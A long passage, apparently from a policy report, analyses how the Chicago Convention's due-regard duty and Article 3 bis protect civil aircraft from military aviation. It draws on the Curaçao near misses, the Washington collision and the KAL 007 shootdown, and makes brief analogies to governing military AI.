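Some flights start under a controller's direction and switch to due regard in the air. In a paper published by ICAO (2015) for a symposium on civil-military cooperation, the FAA advised settling the status of such a flight before the aircraft leaves the controller's radio frequency. If the pilot and controller misunderstand each other, each may think the other is responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of other traffic.

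### Flights without transponders over the Baltic

Air forces switch off their aircraft's transponders to hide from an adversary. An airliner's collision-avoidance system relies on other aircraft's transponders, so it cannot warn the crew about an aircraft whose transponder is off.

European complaints have mainly concerned Russian flights over the Baltic Sea. On 12 December 2014 a Russian military aircraft flew south of Sweden with its transponder off, near the path of an airliner that had left Copenhagen for Poznań. Swedish officials said there was a risk of collision. Russia's defence ministry replied that the aircraft were more than 70 kilometres apart, which would mean there was no near miss. Article 3(d) sets no minimum distance that could settle such a dispute.

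In July 2016 Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, proposed that all military aircraft over the Baltic should use transponders, and Vladimir Putin said Russia would raise the idea with NATO. Military flights without transponders continued. On 19 September 2025, according to Estonia, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace without flight plans, working transponders or radio contact with controllers. Russia denied that they had left international airspace. If Estonia is right, the fighters clearly breached Article 3(c) by entering without permission. Flying without transponders was probably more dangerous to airliners, but no article of the Convention requires military aircraft to use them.

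### The near misses at Curaçao

In late 2025 the United States was building up forces in the southern Caribbean during a confrontation with Venezuela. Curaçao, a self-governing island in the Kingdom of the Netherlands about 40 miles north of Venezuela, manages the local flight information region. BES Reporter's *Near-collision between passenger aircraft and military plane near Curaçao* reports that on 22 November the island's aviation authority warned pilots about unidentified traffic around Aruba, Curaçao and Bonaire.

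On 12 December, JetBlue flight 1112, an Airbus A320 bound for New York, was climbing out of Curaçao when a US Air Force tanker crossed in front of it. The crew stopped the climb. Rugaber (2025) reports in the Associated Press article *JetBlue flight near Venezuela avoids midair collision with U.S. Air Force tanker* that the pilot said the tanker was at the same altitude with its transponder off, and estimated that it was two to five miles away. Controllers usually keep airliners at the same altitude at least five miles apart, so even the highest estimate only just meets that minimum, and no controller was keeping these two aircraft apart.

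The next day, the pilots of a Falcon 900EX business jet flying from Aruba to Miami told controllers in Curaçao that they had been "climbing right into" a large aircraft at about 26,000 feet. Saudi Gazette's *Second near midair collision reported near Venezuela involving US Air Force tanker* (2025), a CNN story, identifies the large aircraft as another Air Force tanker. The Curaçao Chronicle reported that no automatic collision warning sounded on either civil aircraft.

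US Southern Command, which runs American military operations in the region, said it was reviewing the matter and told ABC News (2025) that its crews follow "established procedures and applicable airspace requirements". This may well be true, because in clear weather a tanker crew that was looking out for other aircraft could meet a condition in the Defense Department's instruction while remaining invisible to an airliner's warning system. But the instruction also imposes a general duty of due regard for all aircraft, and making an airliner stop climbing is hard to reconcile with that duty.

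Curaçao's legal position depends on where the tankers were. Within 12 nautical miles of the island, they needed authorization under Article 3(c), and the government could attach conditions to it. Farther out, they only had to fly with due regard. AirlineGeeks' *JetBlue Pilot Reports Near Miss With Air Force Aircraft*, citing Reuters, places the first encounter about 40 miles off the Venezuelan coast. Curaçao is roughly that far from the coast too, so the figure does not show which rule applied.

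The governments fixed the immediate problem without answering that question. On 15 December the Parliament of Curaçao passed motions about "dark aircraft" that hide from civil monitoring. Three days later, officials from the American consulate, the US Air Force, the Dutch defence ministry and the islands' aviation authorities met at the American consul general's initiative. According to the Government of Curaçao's *Onmiddellijke maatregelen voor de veiligheid van het luchtverkeer* (2025), they agreed on the use of transponders for military flights in Curaçao's airspace, effective immediately, and planned further talks on a lasting arrangement. Curaçao Chronicle's *Netherlands Raises Air Safety Concerns With United States After Near-Misses Over Curaçao* (2025) reports that the Dutch government also raised its concerns with the US government, and that the commander of the Dutch armed forces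 spoke to his American counterpart.

The agreement came six days after the first near miss, far sooner than a formal complaint to ICAO could have been resolved, but nearly four weeks after Curaçao had warned pilots about the danger. Curaçao's announcement refers to military flights within the island's airspace, which may not include the much larger international part of the region it manages. When the United States carried out airstrikes in Venezuela on 3 January 2026, the FAA restricted American civil flights in the whole region to keep them away from the fighting. Safe Airspace's *Curacao*, an entry in a database of airspace risks, records that the FAA lifted the restriction within 24 hours.

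### Jamming of satellite navigation

Armed forces jam satellite navigation signals to confuse drones and missiles, and the jamming also affects airliners within range. In April 2024 two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back to Helsinki because the approach depended on satellite signals and interference prevented them from landing. Estonia blamed Russia for the interference. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu for about a month, until the airport had an approach that used ground beacons.

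Article 3(d) is a poor fit for this danger because it applies to regulations for state aircraft, and a jammer on the ground is not an aircraft. The more relevant treaty is the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, which prohibits harmful interference with other countries' radio services. But its Article 48 leaves states "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", which must follow the interference rules only so far as possible. The Chicago Convention has much the same combination of a military exclusion and a weak duty of care. The telecommunication rules have not kept the signals clear, and Tartu recovered because its airport stopped relying on them.

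### The Washington collision and other domestic cases

The worst recent collision between a military and a civil aircraft killed all 67 people aboard a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet arriving from Wichita, Kansas. It happened on the night of 29 January 2025 over the Potomac River, beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. Both aircraft were American and on domestic flights, so no other state's rights were involved, and American law, not Article 3, governed the case. The collision is still useful evidence about coordination because most of the obstacles seen at Curaçao were absent. The same controller was talking to both crews, could follow both aircraft on radar and had authority over both.

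*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave Congress the investigators' analysis of the collision between a helicopter and a jet. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States. The helicopter was following a published helicopter route down the river on a pilot's annual evaluation flight with night vision goggles. The controller had asked the jet to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, which took it across that route.

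About two minutes before the collision, when the aircraft were some 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the helicopter that a jet was circling to runway 33. Poor radio reception kept the crew from hearing the word "circling". The instructor on board reported the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. Five airliners were approaching from the south in the dark, so the crew could easily have been watching the wrong one.

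A conflict alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the impact. The controller asked whether the helicopter had the jet in sight and told it to pass behind. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds during the instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again reported the jet in sight. The aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level and 2,500 feet from the runway.

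The controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, with 12 aircraft on the frequency about 90 seconds before the collision. The tower had enough staff to separate the two jobs, and the NTSB found that combining them had reduced the controller's situational awareness. AVweb's *NTSB: DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable* reports that the probable cause centred on the placement of the helicopter route, and that the board made 50 new safety recommendations. The board did not put the main blame on the people involved. The helicopter was above the route's 200-foot ceiling near the airport, but investigators had already calculated that even a helicopter at the permitted height could pass only about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33.

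The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports failures of airspace design, oversight and risk management at both the FAA and the Army. The analysis Homendy presented also lists a lack of proactive data sharing. Daily contact between the two had made the arrangement feel normal, and pilots had avoided other aircraft by sight so often that controllers expected it to work. The FAA closed that stretch of the route to most helicopters in March 2025, after the NTSB urged it to act. It could act quickly because it had authority over everyone flying the route. No authority has that power over military flights in international airspace.

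Other domestic cases also involve communication failures between people who were supposed to cooperate. In July 2025 an airliner near Minot, North Dakota, manoeuvred aggressively to avoid a B-52 bomber. AP News' *NTSB focused on controllers after B-52 bomber and two planes nearly collided* (2025) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that the bomber nearly hit a small private aircraft shortly afterwards. In the Netherlands, an air force F-16 and a light aircraft nearly collided near Elburg on 16 November 2023. Tieman and Brekelmans (2026), then the Dutch infrastructure and defence ministers, told parliament how they were responding to the Dutch Safety Board's report, which appeared almost two years after the incident.

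### How often it happens

There is no reliable worldwide count of close calls between military and civil aircraft. A civil crew reports only the aircraft it notices, and one without a transponder is easy to miss. Governments define near misses differently, and records of classified flights are not public. Reports may rise because the danger has grown, or just because an accident has drawn more attention to the problem.

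Close encounters between aircraft can be counted well at a local level. The NTSB found 15,214 occasions at Washington's National Airport between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, the two aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The figures include civilian helicopters, so they don't measure military risk alone, but they show that the danger was visible in the FAA's data before anyone died. In 2025 Dutch civil and military bodies agreed to analyse reports of near misses together, which should reveal patterns that neither would see in its own records. Nothing comparable covers the high seas, where such an analysis would require a foreign air force to hand over its flight tracks.

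### Whether due regard can be enforced

Maluf-Mas wants ICAO to replace national interpretations with clear and enforceable requirements, including transponders, contact with controllers and minimum distances near disputed airspace. The argument relies mainly on two collisions. In April 2001, an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and the Chinese aircraft and its pilot were lost. In March 2023, an American drone crashed into the Black Sea after two Russian fighters intercepted it. The United States accused China and Russia of unsafe flying. China objected to the surveillance itself, and Russia complained that the drone had flown without a transponder in a zone Russia had declared off limits.

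These cases show governments using "due regard" to mean incompatible rules. But they are weaker evidence about Article 3(d), because they involved only military aircraft and the article protects civil ones. The governments disagreed about whether one state may spy on another from international airspace, and a rule on transponders would not settle that.

Other obstacles to the proposal are Article 3(a), which excludes state aircraft from the Convention, and American opposition to regulating state aircraft through ICAO. ICAO could still publish a recommended minimum distance, which governments could adopt in their own rules. This would be useful even without enforcement. In 2014, it would have given Sweden and Russia a shared standard for how far apart their aircraft should have been, though they could still have disagreed about where the aircraft were.

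Others would answer that the duty of due regard works because everyone shares the danger. A tanker crew that hits an airliner will probably die too. The tanker's government also has citizens on airliners, so it wants other air forces to be careful around them. On this view a vague duty is enough, since foreign ministries can invoke it and the people who run the airspace can work out the details. The Curaçao case fits this account well, because the Americans called the meeting themselves after an American airliner had been in danger, and the Netherlands is an ally.

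This argument does not fit the Baltic. Russian crews face the same physical risk as American ones, but their government has more to gain from hiding their flights, and the people who would have to work out the details barely trust each other. The Washington collision also weakens the argument. The Army crew shared the danger completely, but that did not prevent the collision, because nobody on board knew how close the jet was.

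Shared danger therefore seems to protect airliners only when the people involved can perceive it in time and have someone to call. Those conditions hold on most days over most of the world, which is probably why collisions are rare. Transponders, controllers and joint planning do much more to create them than Article 3(d) does. The article did give the Pentagon a legal reason to write procedures for its crews, and it prevents any government from arguing that its air force has no responsibility for civil safety. It could do little about a state that had decided to accept the risk. An equivalent duty for military AI would also lack the help of a crew on board who share the danger, since the operators of a model may be nowhere near the people it harms.

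## The KAL 007 shootdown and the drafting of Article 3 bis

Article 3(d) requires governments to consider the safety of airliners when they write rules for their air forces, but it does not deal with a government that orders a pilot to fire at one. States adopted a rule against that, Article 3 bis, in May 1984, eight months after a Soviet fighter destroyed Korean Air Lines flight 007 (KAL 007) and killed all 269 people on board. The Soviet commanders thought they were attacking an American spy plane. They had only a few minutes, at night, to decide whether the aircraft was civil or military, and they had almost none of the evidence that lawyers use to classify a flight under Article 3(b).

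### The navigation error

KAL 007 was a scheduled flight from New York to Seoul with a stop in Anchorage, Alaska. It left Anchorage at 13:00 UTC on 31 August 1983. The planned route crossed the North Pacific and passed within about 20 miles of Soviet airspace near the Kamchatka Peninsula.

The Boeing 747's autopilot could either hold a compass heading or follow a programmed route using the inertial navigation system, which calculates an aircraft's position from its own movements. Three minutes after take-off, the aircraft settled on a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees and held it for more than five hours. ICAO's second investigation, completed in 1993, concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched to the navigation system too late. The system could take over only within 7.5 nautical miles of the planned track. Farther away, the autopilot kept holding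 the old heading.

The aircraft was about 12 nautical miles off course when the crew reported passing Bethel in western Alaska, and about 160 as it approached Kamchatka. ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* records no evidence that the crew ever noticed. American representatives told the investigators that personnel at military radar stations in Alaska had not known at the time that the flight was off course.

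### The interception

A US Air Force RC-135, a four-engined reconnaissance aircraft, was circling northeast of Kamchatka that night, and KAL 007 passed south of it at about 16:00. The pattern resembled earlier American flights, so Soviet air defence command assumed that the aircraft approaching the coast was the RC-135. At least four fighters took off from Kamchatka. Soviet radar then lost the airliner for nine minutes, and controllers sent fighters east towards a guessed position. According to ICAO, the fighters never reached the airliner and had to return to base at 17:06.

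The airliner crossed Kamchatka and flew on towards Sakhalin Island, where the commanding general heard at 17:27 that an RC-135 was on its way. The Soviet tapes and transcripts that ICAO obtained in 1993 show what happened next:

- **17:52.** The aircraft's steady track raises doubts, and someone asks whether it could be Soviet.
- **17:53.** Ground controllers receive an order to destroy it if it crosses the border.
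- **18:08.** A fighter pilot sees it from about five kilometres away but cannot tell its type in the dark. Someone suggests that four vapour trails would mean an RC-135.
- **18:09.** A controller receives an order to destroy it, and then an order to wait until it has crossed the border, because others are worried about an attack over the high seas.
- **Shortly after 18:12.** The fighter queries it with the Soviet electronic identification system and gets no response.
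- **18:16.** By now it is back in Soviet airspace and about to cross southern Sakhalin.
- **18:17.** An air defence officer mentions that it might be a passenger aircraft. After some confusion about whether it is showing lights, the order to destroy it is confirmed with the comment "If there are no lights it cannot be a passenger".
- **18:26.** At least one of two missiles hits it.

These checks could not distinguish an airliner from a spy plane. A 747 also has four engines, and a foreign aircraft would not answer a Soviet identification signal whether it was civil or military. The fighter pilot flashed his lights and fired his cannon to attract the crew's attention, but ICAO could not establish how close he was, and the crew never knew he was there. During the interception the 747 climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet. Airliners often climb as they burn fuel, but the Soviet side took this as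 an attempt to escape.

ICAO found that time had become the commanders' main concern because the aircraft was about to leave Sakhalin. If they waited for a better identification, they would lose their chance to attack. But an aircraft that was leaving was becoming less of a threat. ICAO could not determine whether it was still in Soviet airspace when the missile hit.

### The spying claim and the flight recorders

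The Soviet government first denied the shootdown, then said that the airliner had been on a "premeditated, pre-planned" intelligence mission and blamed the United States for the deaths. *Limitations on the Right to Use Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders* (McCarthy, 1984) summarises the Soviet account to the UN Security Council, in which fighters called the airliner on the international emergency frequency, 121.5 megahertz, and fired tracer shells along its path. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of knowingly shooting down an airliner. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* reports that American intelligence soon had intercepts showing that the Soviet side had believed it was a spy plane.

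ICAO's first investigation, in late 1983, could not settle the matter because the Soviet Union refused to let the investigators visit. According to Augustin (1998), *ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders*, a thesis on these cases, they had no flight recorders and no recordings of Soviet controllers talking to the fighter pilots. They rejected the spying theory and favoured two possible explanations, the constant heading and a ten-degree error in the longitude the crew had entered at Anchorage. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviewed their work and found it difficult to endorse either explanation because each left some facts unexplained.

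Soviet divers had recovered both recorders within about two months of the crash. When Soviet delegates criticised ICAO's report as incomplete in March 1984, their own government held the missing evidence. Russia gave ICAO the recorders' tapes, along with recordings from the command centres, in January 1993, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

The flight data recorder ruled out a major failure of the navigation equipment and confirmed the constant heading, which only an autopilot could have held so exactly. The voice recorder captured the crew chatting casually and joking with the crew of another flight between 17:54 and 18:15, while armed fighters approached from behind. The Soviet recordings weakened Moscow's account of the interception. ICAO found that nobody had tried to call the airliner on 121.5 megahertz or on any other VHF or HF frequency.

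This is strong evidence against the claim that the crew were spying. An ordinary mistake explains the whole track, and nothing on the tapes suggests that the crew knew where they were. The evidence is weaker on what the American authorities knew. McCarthy describes an argument by David Pearson, a doctoral student at Yale, that American agencies must have seen the airliner stray and chose not to warn it so that they could watch the Soviet defences react. The Reagan administration denied this. ICAO's later finding also contradicts Pearson, but it relies on what American representatives told ICAO, including that no recorded data from the RC-135 was available.

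The American charge that the Soviets knowingly attacked an airliner does not fit the tapes either. The commanders had doubts and gave the order without resolving them. The CIA (1986) came close to this view in a letter to Senator Jesse Helms, which blamed Soviet forces for failing to identify the airliner while they still had time to force it down without killing anyone.

ICAO's Council released the second report in June 1993 but did not endorse it, according to a British telegram, UKREP ICAO Montreal's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993). Britain had argued that the Council was not a tribunal and should not rule on the facts. States had already changed the Chicago Convention while the Soviet Union still held the flight recorders.

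### Earlier attacks that brought no amendment

Before KAL 007, states had passed up several chances to write a rule protecting civil aircraft that strayed across borders. After Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955, ICAO's Secretary General saw a need for international rules, but in 1958 the Council decided not to refer the question to its Legal Committee. After Israel shot down a Libyan airliner over Sinai in 1973, France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom proposed an amendment against interfering by force with another state's aircraft, but it failed to win two-thirds of the Assembly. ICAO's technical guidance advised against using weapons when intercepting civil aircraft, but it was not binding.

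The closest warning came on 20 April 1978, when Korean Air Lines flight 902, a Boeing 707 flying from Paris to Seoul via Anchorage, strayed over the Soviet Union's Kola Peninsula. A Soviet fighter fired on it, killing two passengers, and the pilot landed on a frozen lake. The airline, the country that fired and the type of mistake were the same as in 1983. No amendment followed, and Augustin does not include the case among the four shootdown investigations he attributes to ICAO.

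Augustin concludes that governments did not think the problem big enough for a treaty rule until 269 people died. Politics probably mattered too, because the Western governments pressing for action in 1983 also wanted the Soviet Union condemned. The precedent is only partly reassuring about whether states can repair an arrangement of this kind, because they wrote the new rule quickly once they wanted one but had ignored attacks on airliners for 28 years.

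### The votes of 1983

South Korea asked for a special session of ICAO's Council, which met on 15 and 16 September 1983. The Council voted 26 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to deplore the destruction of the airliner and order an investigation. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia voted against. India abstained, having argued that the Council should suspend judgement until it had the facts. The Council also accepted a French proposal to call a special Assembly to consider amending the Convention.

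The regular Assembly, which opened a few days later, endorsed these decisions by 65 votes to 10, with 26 abstentions. Switzerland's delegation called the attack "out of all proportion" to anything the airliner might have done wrong. Several Eastern European delegations talked instead about the violation of Soviet airspace. In March 1984, after the first investigation, the Council went further and condemned the attack, but only 20 of its members voted in favour.

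In the Assembly vote, 65 of the 101 states voting were in favor, slightly short of the two-thirds of the Assembly that an amendment needed. An amendment would then need ratification by 102 states. A text that mainly condemned the Soviet Union could easily have failed at either stage.

### From the Franco-Austrian draft to the final text

France and Austria each proposed an amendment in the autumn of 1983 and merged their texts before the special Assembly opened in Montreal on 24 April 1984. Their joint draft contained a promise not to use force against aircraft, a right to order intruders to land, and a duty on governments to make their own aircraft obey. The United States made a similar proposal. South Korea wanted the Assembly to be able to suspend or expel states that broke the rule.

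Under the Soviet draft, states were also to refrain from using weapons against intruding civil aircraft, but this would not detract from a state's right "to protect its sovereignty or safeguard its security". A government that fires at an aircraft will nearly always claim to be doing one or the other, so the exception would have left the rule with very little effect.

A working group of 23 delegations started largely from the Franco-Austrian draft and produced a compromise. Augustin's account of the debates explains most of the changes.

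| Franco-Austrian draft | Final text | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Each state "undertakes to refrain" | States "recognize that every State must refrain" | To present the ban as existing law that binds all states |
| "Use of force" | "Use of weapons" | Intercepting an aircraft already involves some force |
| Aircraft "of the other contracting State" | "Civil aircraft in flight" | To protect aircraft from countries outside ICAO as well |
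| Names Article 51 of the UN Charter, on self-defence | Refers to the Charter in general | Delegations were split over naming Article 51 |
| Landing orders must follow ICAO's annexes | Landing orders must follow international law and the weapons ban | Some states objected to tying the treaty to its annexes |

The Assembly adopted Article 3 bis unanimously on 10 May 1984. According to ICAO's *Amendment of Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984), the article still needed 102 ratifications. It did not receive them until 1998.

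### The ban on weapons

Under paragraph (a), every state "must refrain" from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A state that intercepts a civil aircraft must not endanger the aircraft or the people on board. A fighter may therefore fly alongside an airliner, signal to it and lead it to an airport, but may not shoot at it, even if the airliner does not respond.

Lawyers have argued about several of these words. Bin Cheng, an air law specialist, thought "refrain" milder than "abstain" and suggested that governments might think they kept some discretion to fire. Augustin replies, more convincingly, that the word follows "must", and that a government can hardly use weapons without creating the danger the same sentence forbids. Cheng also took the ban to cover a state's own aircraft, because the drafters had deleted the reference to other states. Augustin and Milde disagree, since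 the drafters made that change to protect aircraft from non-member countries and the Convention deals with international aviation.

Article 3 bis restricts the use of weapons only against civil aircraft "in flight", so it does not cover aircraft on the ground. Cheng thought the drafters wanted to let police or soldiers storm a hijacked aircraft at an airport. Officers could therefore shoot at a foreign helicopter picking up an escaping prisoner from a prison yard, but would have to stop once it took off.

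Paragraph (a) ends by preserving states' rights and obligations under the UN Charter. Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The Soviet delegation did not want Article 51 named, because naming it would allow force only against aggression and not against other illegal flights. Ghana objected for a different reason, arguing that an armed aircraft about to attack would no longer be civil, so Article 3 bis would not protect it. Augustin agrees with Ghana and concludes that, read literally, the exception covers no cases and the ban is absolute.

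### Landing orders, obedience and misuse

Paragraph (b) recognises a state's right to order a civil aircraft to land at a designated airport if the aircraft is over its territory without authority, or if the state has reasonable grounds to think it is being used for a purpose "inconsistent with the aims of this Convention". The state can also give other instructions, such as an order to turn back. It must respect the weapons ban when enforcing these orders, and it must publish its rules on interception.

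The Convention never lists its aims. In the debates, Cuba's examples of misuse included espionage, infiltration and smuggling, and Peru's included drug trafficking and gun running. Governments therefore have wide discretion over which aircraft they order to land, but not over what they may do if the pilot refuses.

Paragraph (c) requires civil aircraft to obey such orders. Each state must write this duty into its law, both for aircraft on its register and for those whose operators are based or permanently resident there, and must provide "severe penalties" for disobedience. An officer of the working group explained that losing a pilot's licence could count as severe. But penalties can influence a crew only if it knows it has received an order, and KAL 007's crew did not know this.

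Paragraph (d) was the hardest to agree on. Poland wanted states to take measures to prevent their aircraft from violating foreign airspace and to correct any that went off course. It said this was needed to "balance the absolute immunity" that paragraph (a) gave to civil aircraft. Britain replied that even the best equipment could not guarantee that aircraft would never stray. It also warned that a government might read the clause as permission to take its own measures against foreign aircraft. A state that shot down an airliner could have blamed the airliner's home country for failing to prevent the intrusion.

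Ghana proposed a compromise, which delegates accepted on the last morning. It requires each state to take appropriate measures to prohibit the "deliberate" use of its civil aircraft for purposes inconsistent with the Convention's aims, so the duty does not cover honest navigation errors. The paragraph's final sentence leaves the ban on weapons unaffected.

The Soviet Union and its allies gained a good deal from these three paragraphs. The treaty confirmed their right to order intruding aircraft to land. It also required other governments to punish pilots who disobeyed, so the state whose airspace they had violated did not have to enforce the rules alone. The ban on misuse answered the Soviet bloc's main complaint about KAL 007, that the West was using airliners to spy, without requiring anyone to accept that the complaint was true. The ban also helped countries such as Cuba, which wanted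 such flights stopped where they started. The text does not mention KAL 007, so the Soviet delegation could vote for it without admitting that the attack had been illegal.

Western governments made these concessions without weakening the ban. The United States called paragraph (d) the most controversial part of the amendment and said it had accepted the paragraph for the sake of consensus. If Article 3 bis had been in force in 1983, the Soviet Union could lawfully have ordered KAL 007 to land, but the crew's failure to respond would not have entitled it to fire.

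### A rule that depends on the target

Article 3(a) still limits the Convention to civil aircraft, yet Article 3 bis restricts what governments may do with their armed forces. The drafters did this by making the rule depend on the status of the aircraft under attack, not the status of the attacker. The ban therefore applies equally to a state's fighters, warships and ground-based missile batteries.

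ICAO therefore did not need to define a military aircraft or certify a fighter, and no air force had to open its bases to inspectors. The rule is also much firmer than the due regard duty, because it forbids an act that other states can usually detect. An airliner's destruction is hard to hide for long, and Moscow's attempt to deny this one failed. A similar rule could in principle limit what militaries do with AI by protecting certain civilian targets.

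But whoever is about to fire still has to identify the target, and Article 3 bis does not specify how carefully. Russia's representative used this gap in 1993. He told ICAO's Council that there had been no doubt that the intruder was a military aircraft, and that the Soviet command had therefore applied its rules for intercepting military aircraft. ICAO's findings contradict his claim that there was no doubt. On his reasoning, though, the less a commander does to identify an aircraft, the easier it is to avoid the rules that protect airliners.

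States dealt with part of this problem elsewhere. ICAO published a manual on interception in 1984 and strengthened the technical annexes, and the changes took effect in November 1986. Canada also proposed a separate convention that would have obliged intercepting states to take "all appropriate measures" to identify an aircraft, but states never adopted one.

A government might also admit that an aircraft was an airliner but argue that spying had made it a state aircraft, since Article 3(b) classifies aircraft by use. Jamaica's delegation wanted to protect only aircraft "engaged in civil aviation", which would have made this argument easier. Kenya and Australia objected that this wording would give governments an excuse to attack, and the Assembly kept the simpler term "civil aircraft". Paragraphs (b) and (d) also weaken the argument because they treat a misused aircraft as still civil, and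 Cuba expressly counted espionage as misuse. A government could still make the argument about an aircraft working directly for a foreign military, but suspicion of spying should not be enough to remove the protection.

### New law or existing law

Whether Article 3 bis created the ban or only restated it affects which states are bound. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, but customary international law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, binds states generally. If the ban was already custom, the Soviet Union broke it in 1983, and states that never ratified the amendment must respect it too.

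The drafters chose the word "recognize" because they wanted to restate existing law, and the preamble of ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* records a general desire to "reaffirm the principle of non-use of weapons". Britain's delegation reviewed treaties, court decisions and state practice and concluded that international law already prohibited force against civil aircraft in peacetime, except in self-defence. Many delegations agreed, including some that opposed an amendment because they thought it unnecessary. Only Tanzania clearly denied that such a rule existed, although Israel spoke of a gap in the law. ICAO's *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993) later repeated that the article "reaffirms" a fundamental principle of general international law.

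Scholars have been less united. Milde and the French judge Gilbert Guillaume thought that the ban on using weapons was already law. Augustin thinks that paragraph (a) is stricter than the custom of 1984. In his view, that custom still allowed a state to fire as a last resort if an intruder threatened important security interests, ignored proper warnings and posed a danger serious enough to justify the response. His example is a private pilot who photographs foreign military bases to sell the pictures and ignores every order to leave. As he describes the old custom, the state could eventually shoot, but Article 3 bis forbids this because taking photographs is not an armed attack.

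Augustin also argues that, in the other paragraphs, the right to order a landing and the aircraft's duty to obey were already law. In his view, the requirement to pass legislation with severe penalties was new, and the duty to prohibit misuse went beyond existing custom in some respects.

His account is more convincing than the claim that the whole article restated existing law. Delegates had good reasons to describe the ban as existing law, since this made the Soviet attack illegal without a retroactive rule and let governments that disliked the amendment say that nothing had changed. Their statements still count as evidence, because a government that has told the Assembly that a rule already binds everyone will find it hard to deny the rule later. But the earlier record was less clear than the speeches suggested. In 1958 and 1973, states had refused to write the rule down, and ICAO's guidance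 before 1984 only advised against using weapons.

The two sides disagree only about exceptional cases. Even the looser custom that Augustin describes would have protected KAL 007, since its crew received no effective warning and the aircraft was about to leave Soviet airspace.

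## How Article 3 bis has been applied since 1984

### Ratification

By the end of 1985, while KAL 007 was still fresh in governments' minds, Article 3 bis had 22 of the 102 ratifications it needed. The pace then dropped, and only three states a year ratified in 1991, 1992 and 1993, bringing the total to 70. The article took effect on 1 October 1998, more than fourteen years after its adoption. Thirteen states ratified in 1998, the most since 1985. Cuba's destruction of two small American aircraft in 1996 may have encouraged ratification, although only three states ratified that year. An AI agency with the same amendment rules could not count on closing a gap in its treaty quickly, even if every government agreed that the gap existed.

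By the end of 2002, ICAO had recorded 123 ratifications of Article 3 bis. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom had ratified it, but India and the United States had not. More states have ratified since. The United States helped negotiate the text but still has not ratified it, so other governments cannot bring a claim against it under Article 3 bis. Customary law on attacking civil aircraft still binds the United States.

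### Five cases compared

The table compares the main shootdowns since 1984. Three of them have reached the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states.

| Case | Deaths | Explanation from the state blamed | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, Persian Gulf, July 1988 | 290 | The United States said a warship's crew mistook it for an attacking fighter | ICAO's Council, ICJ | The Council deplored the incident, and the United States paid compensation in a 1996 settlement |
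| Two Brothers to the Rescue aircraft, north of Cuba, February 1996 | 4 | Cuba said they had violated its airspace | ICAO's Council, UN Security Council, an American court | The Security Council condemned the use of weapons, and the court awarded damages |
| Malaysia Airlines MH17, eastern Ukraine, July 2014 | 298 | Russia denies any involvement | Dutch criminal court, ICAO's Council, European Court of Human Rights, ICJ | Three convictions, two international findings against Russia, and an appeal to the ICJ |
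| Ukraine International 752, near Tehran, January 2020 | 176 | Iran said an air defence unit mistook it for a hostile target | ICAO's Council, ICJ | The Council rejected Iran's objections in March 2025, and Iran appealed in April |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, near Grozny, December 2024 | 38 | Russia said missiles aimed at Ukrainian drones exploded near it | Accident investigation led by Kazakhstan, direct talks | Russia apologised and, in October 2025, promised compensation |

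The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's equipment recorded it climbing. The crew had called the aircraft on emergency frequencies and received no answer. ICAO's investigators found that American warships in the area had no equipment for listening to ordinary civil air traffic control, which they could have used to identify the aircraft.

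In March 1989, ICAO's Council "deplored" the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 and attributed it to errors of identification. In 1984 it had condemned the Soviet Union for shooting down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which also involved misidentification. Augustin concludes that political factors clearly influenced ICAO's decisions in such cases, and the different wording is consistent with that. But the United States had also admitted at once that its ship had fired, while the Soviet Union hid the flight recorders, and the Soviet commanders had much longer to identify their target. Iran took the United States to the ICJ in 1989. They settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

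The 1996 attack was different because the Cuban pilots could see that they were chasing small Cessnas. The planes belonged to Brothers to the Rescue, a group of Cuban exiles in Miami who searched the sea for people fleeing on rafts. The group had annoyed the Cuban government by dropping leaflets over Havana. A Cuban MiG-29 destroyed two of its three aircraft. ICAO's investigation found that both attacks took place outside Cuban airspace and that Cuba had not tried to warn the aircraft by radio or lead them away. Even if the aircraft had been inside Cuban airspace, as Cuba claimed, Article 3 bis would have allowed Cuba only to order them to land or leave.

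In February 1996, Cuban military aircraft shot down two civilian planes flown by the Miami-based exile group Brothers to the Rescue, killing four people. Article 3 bis was not yet in force, but the UN Security Council could still invoke it by describing it as a codification of customary law, in a resolution on which Russia and China abstained. A US federal court later awarded about $187 million to the families of three of the four victims under an American terrorism statute.

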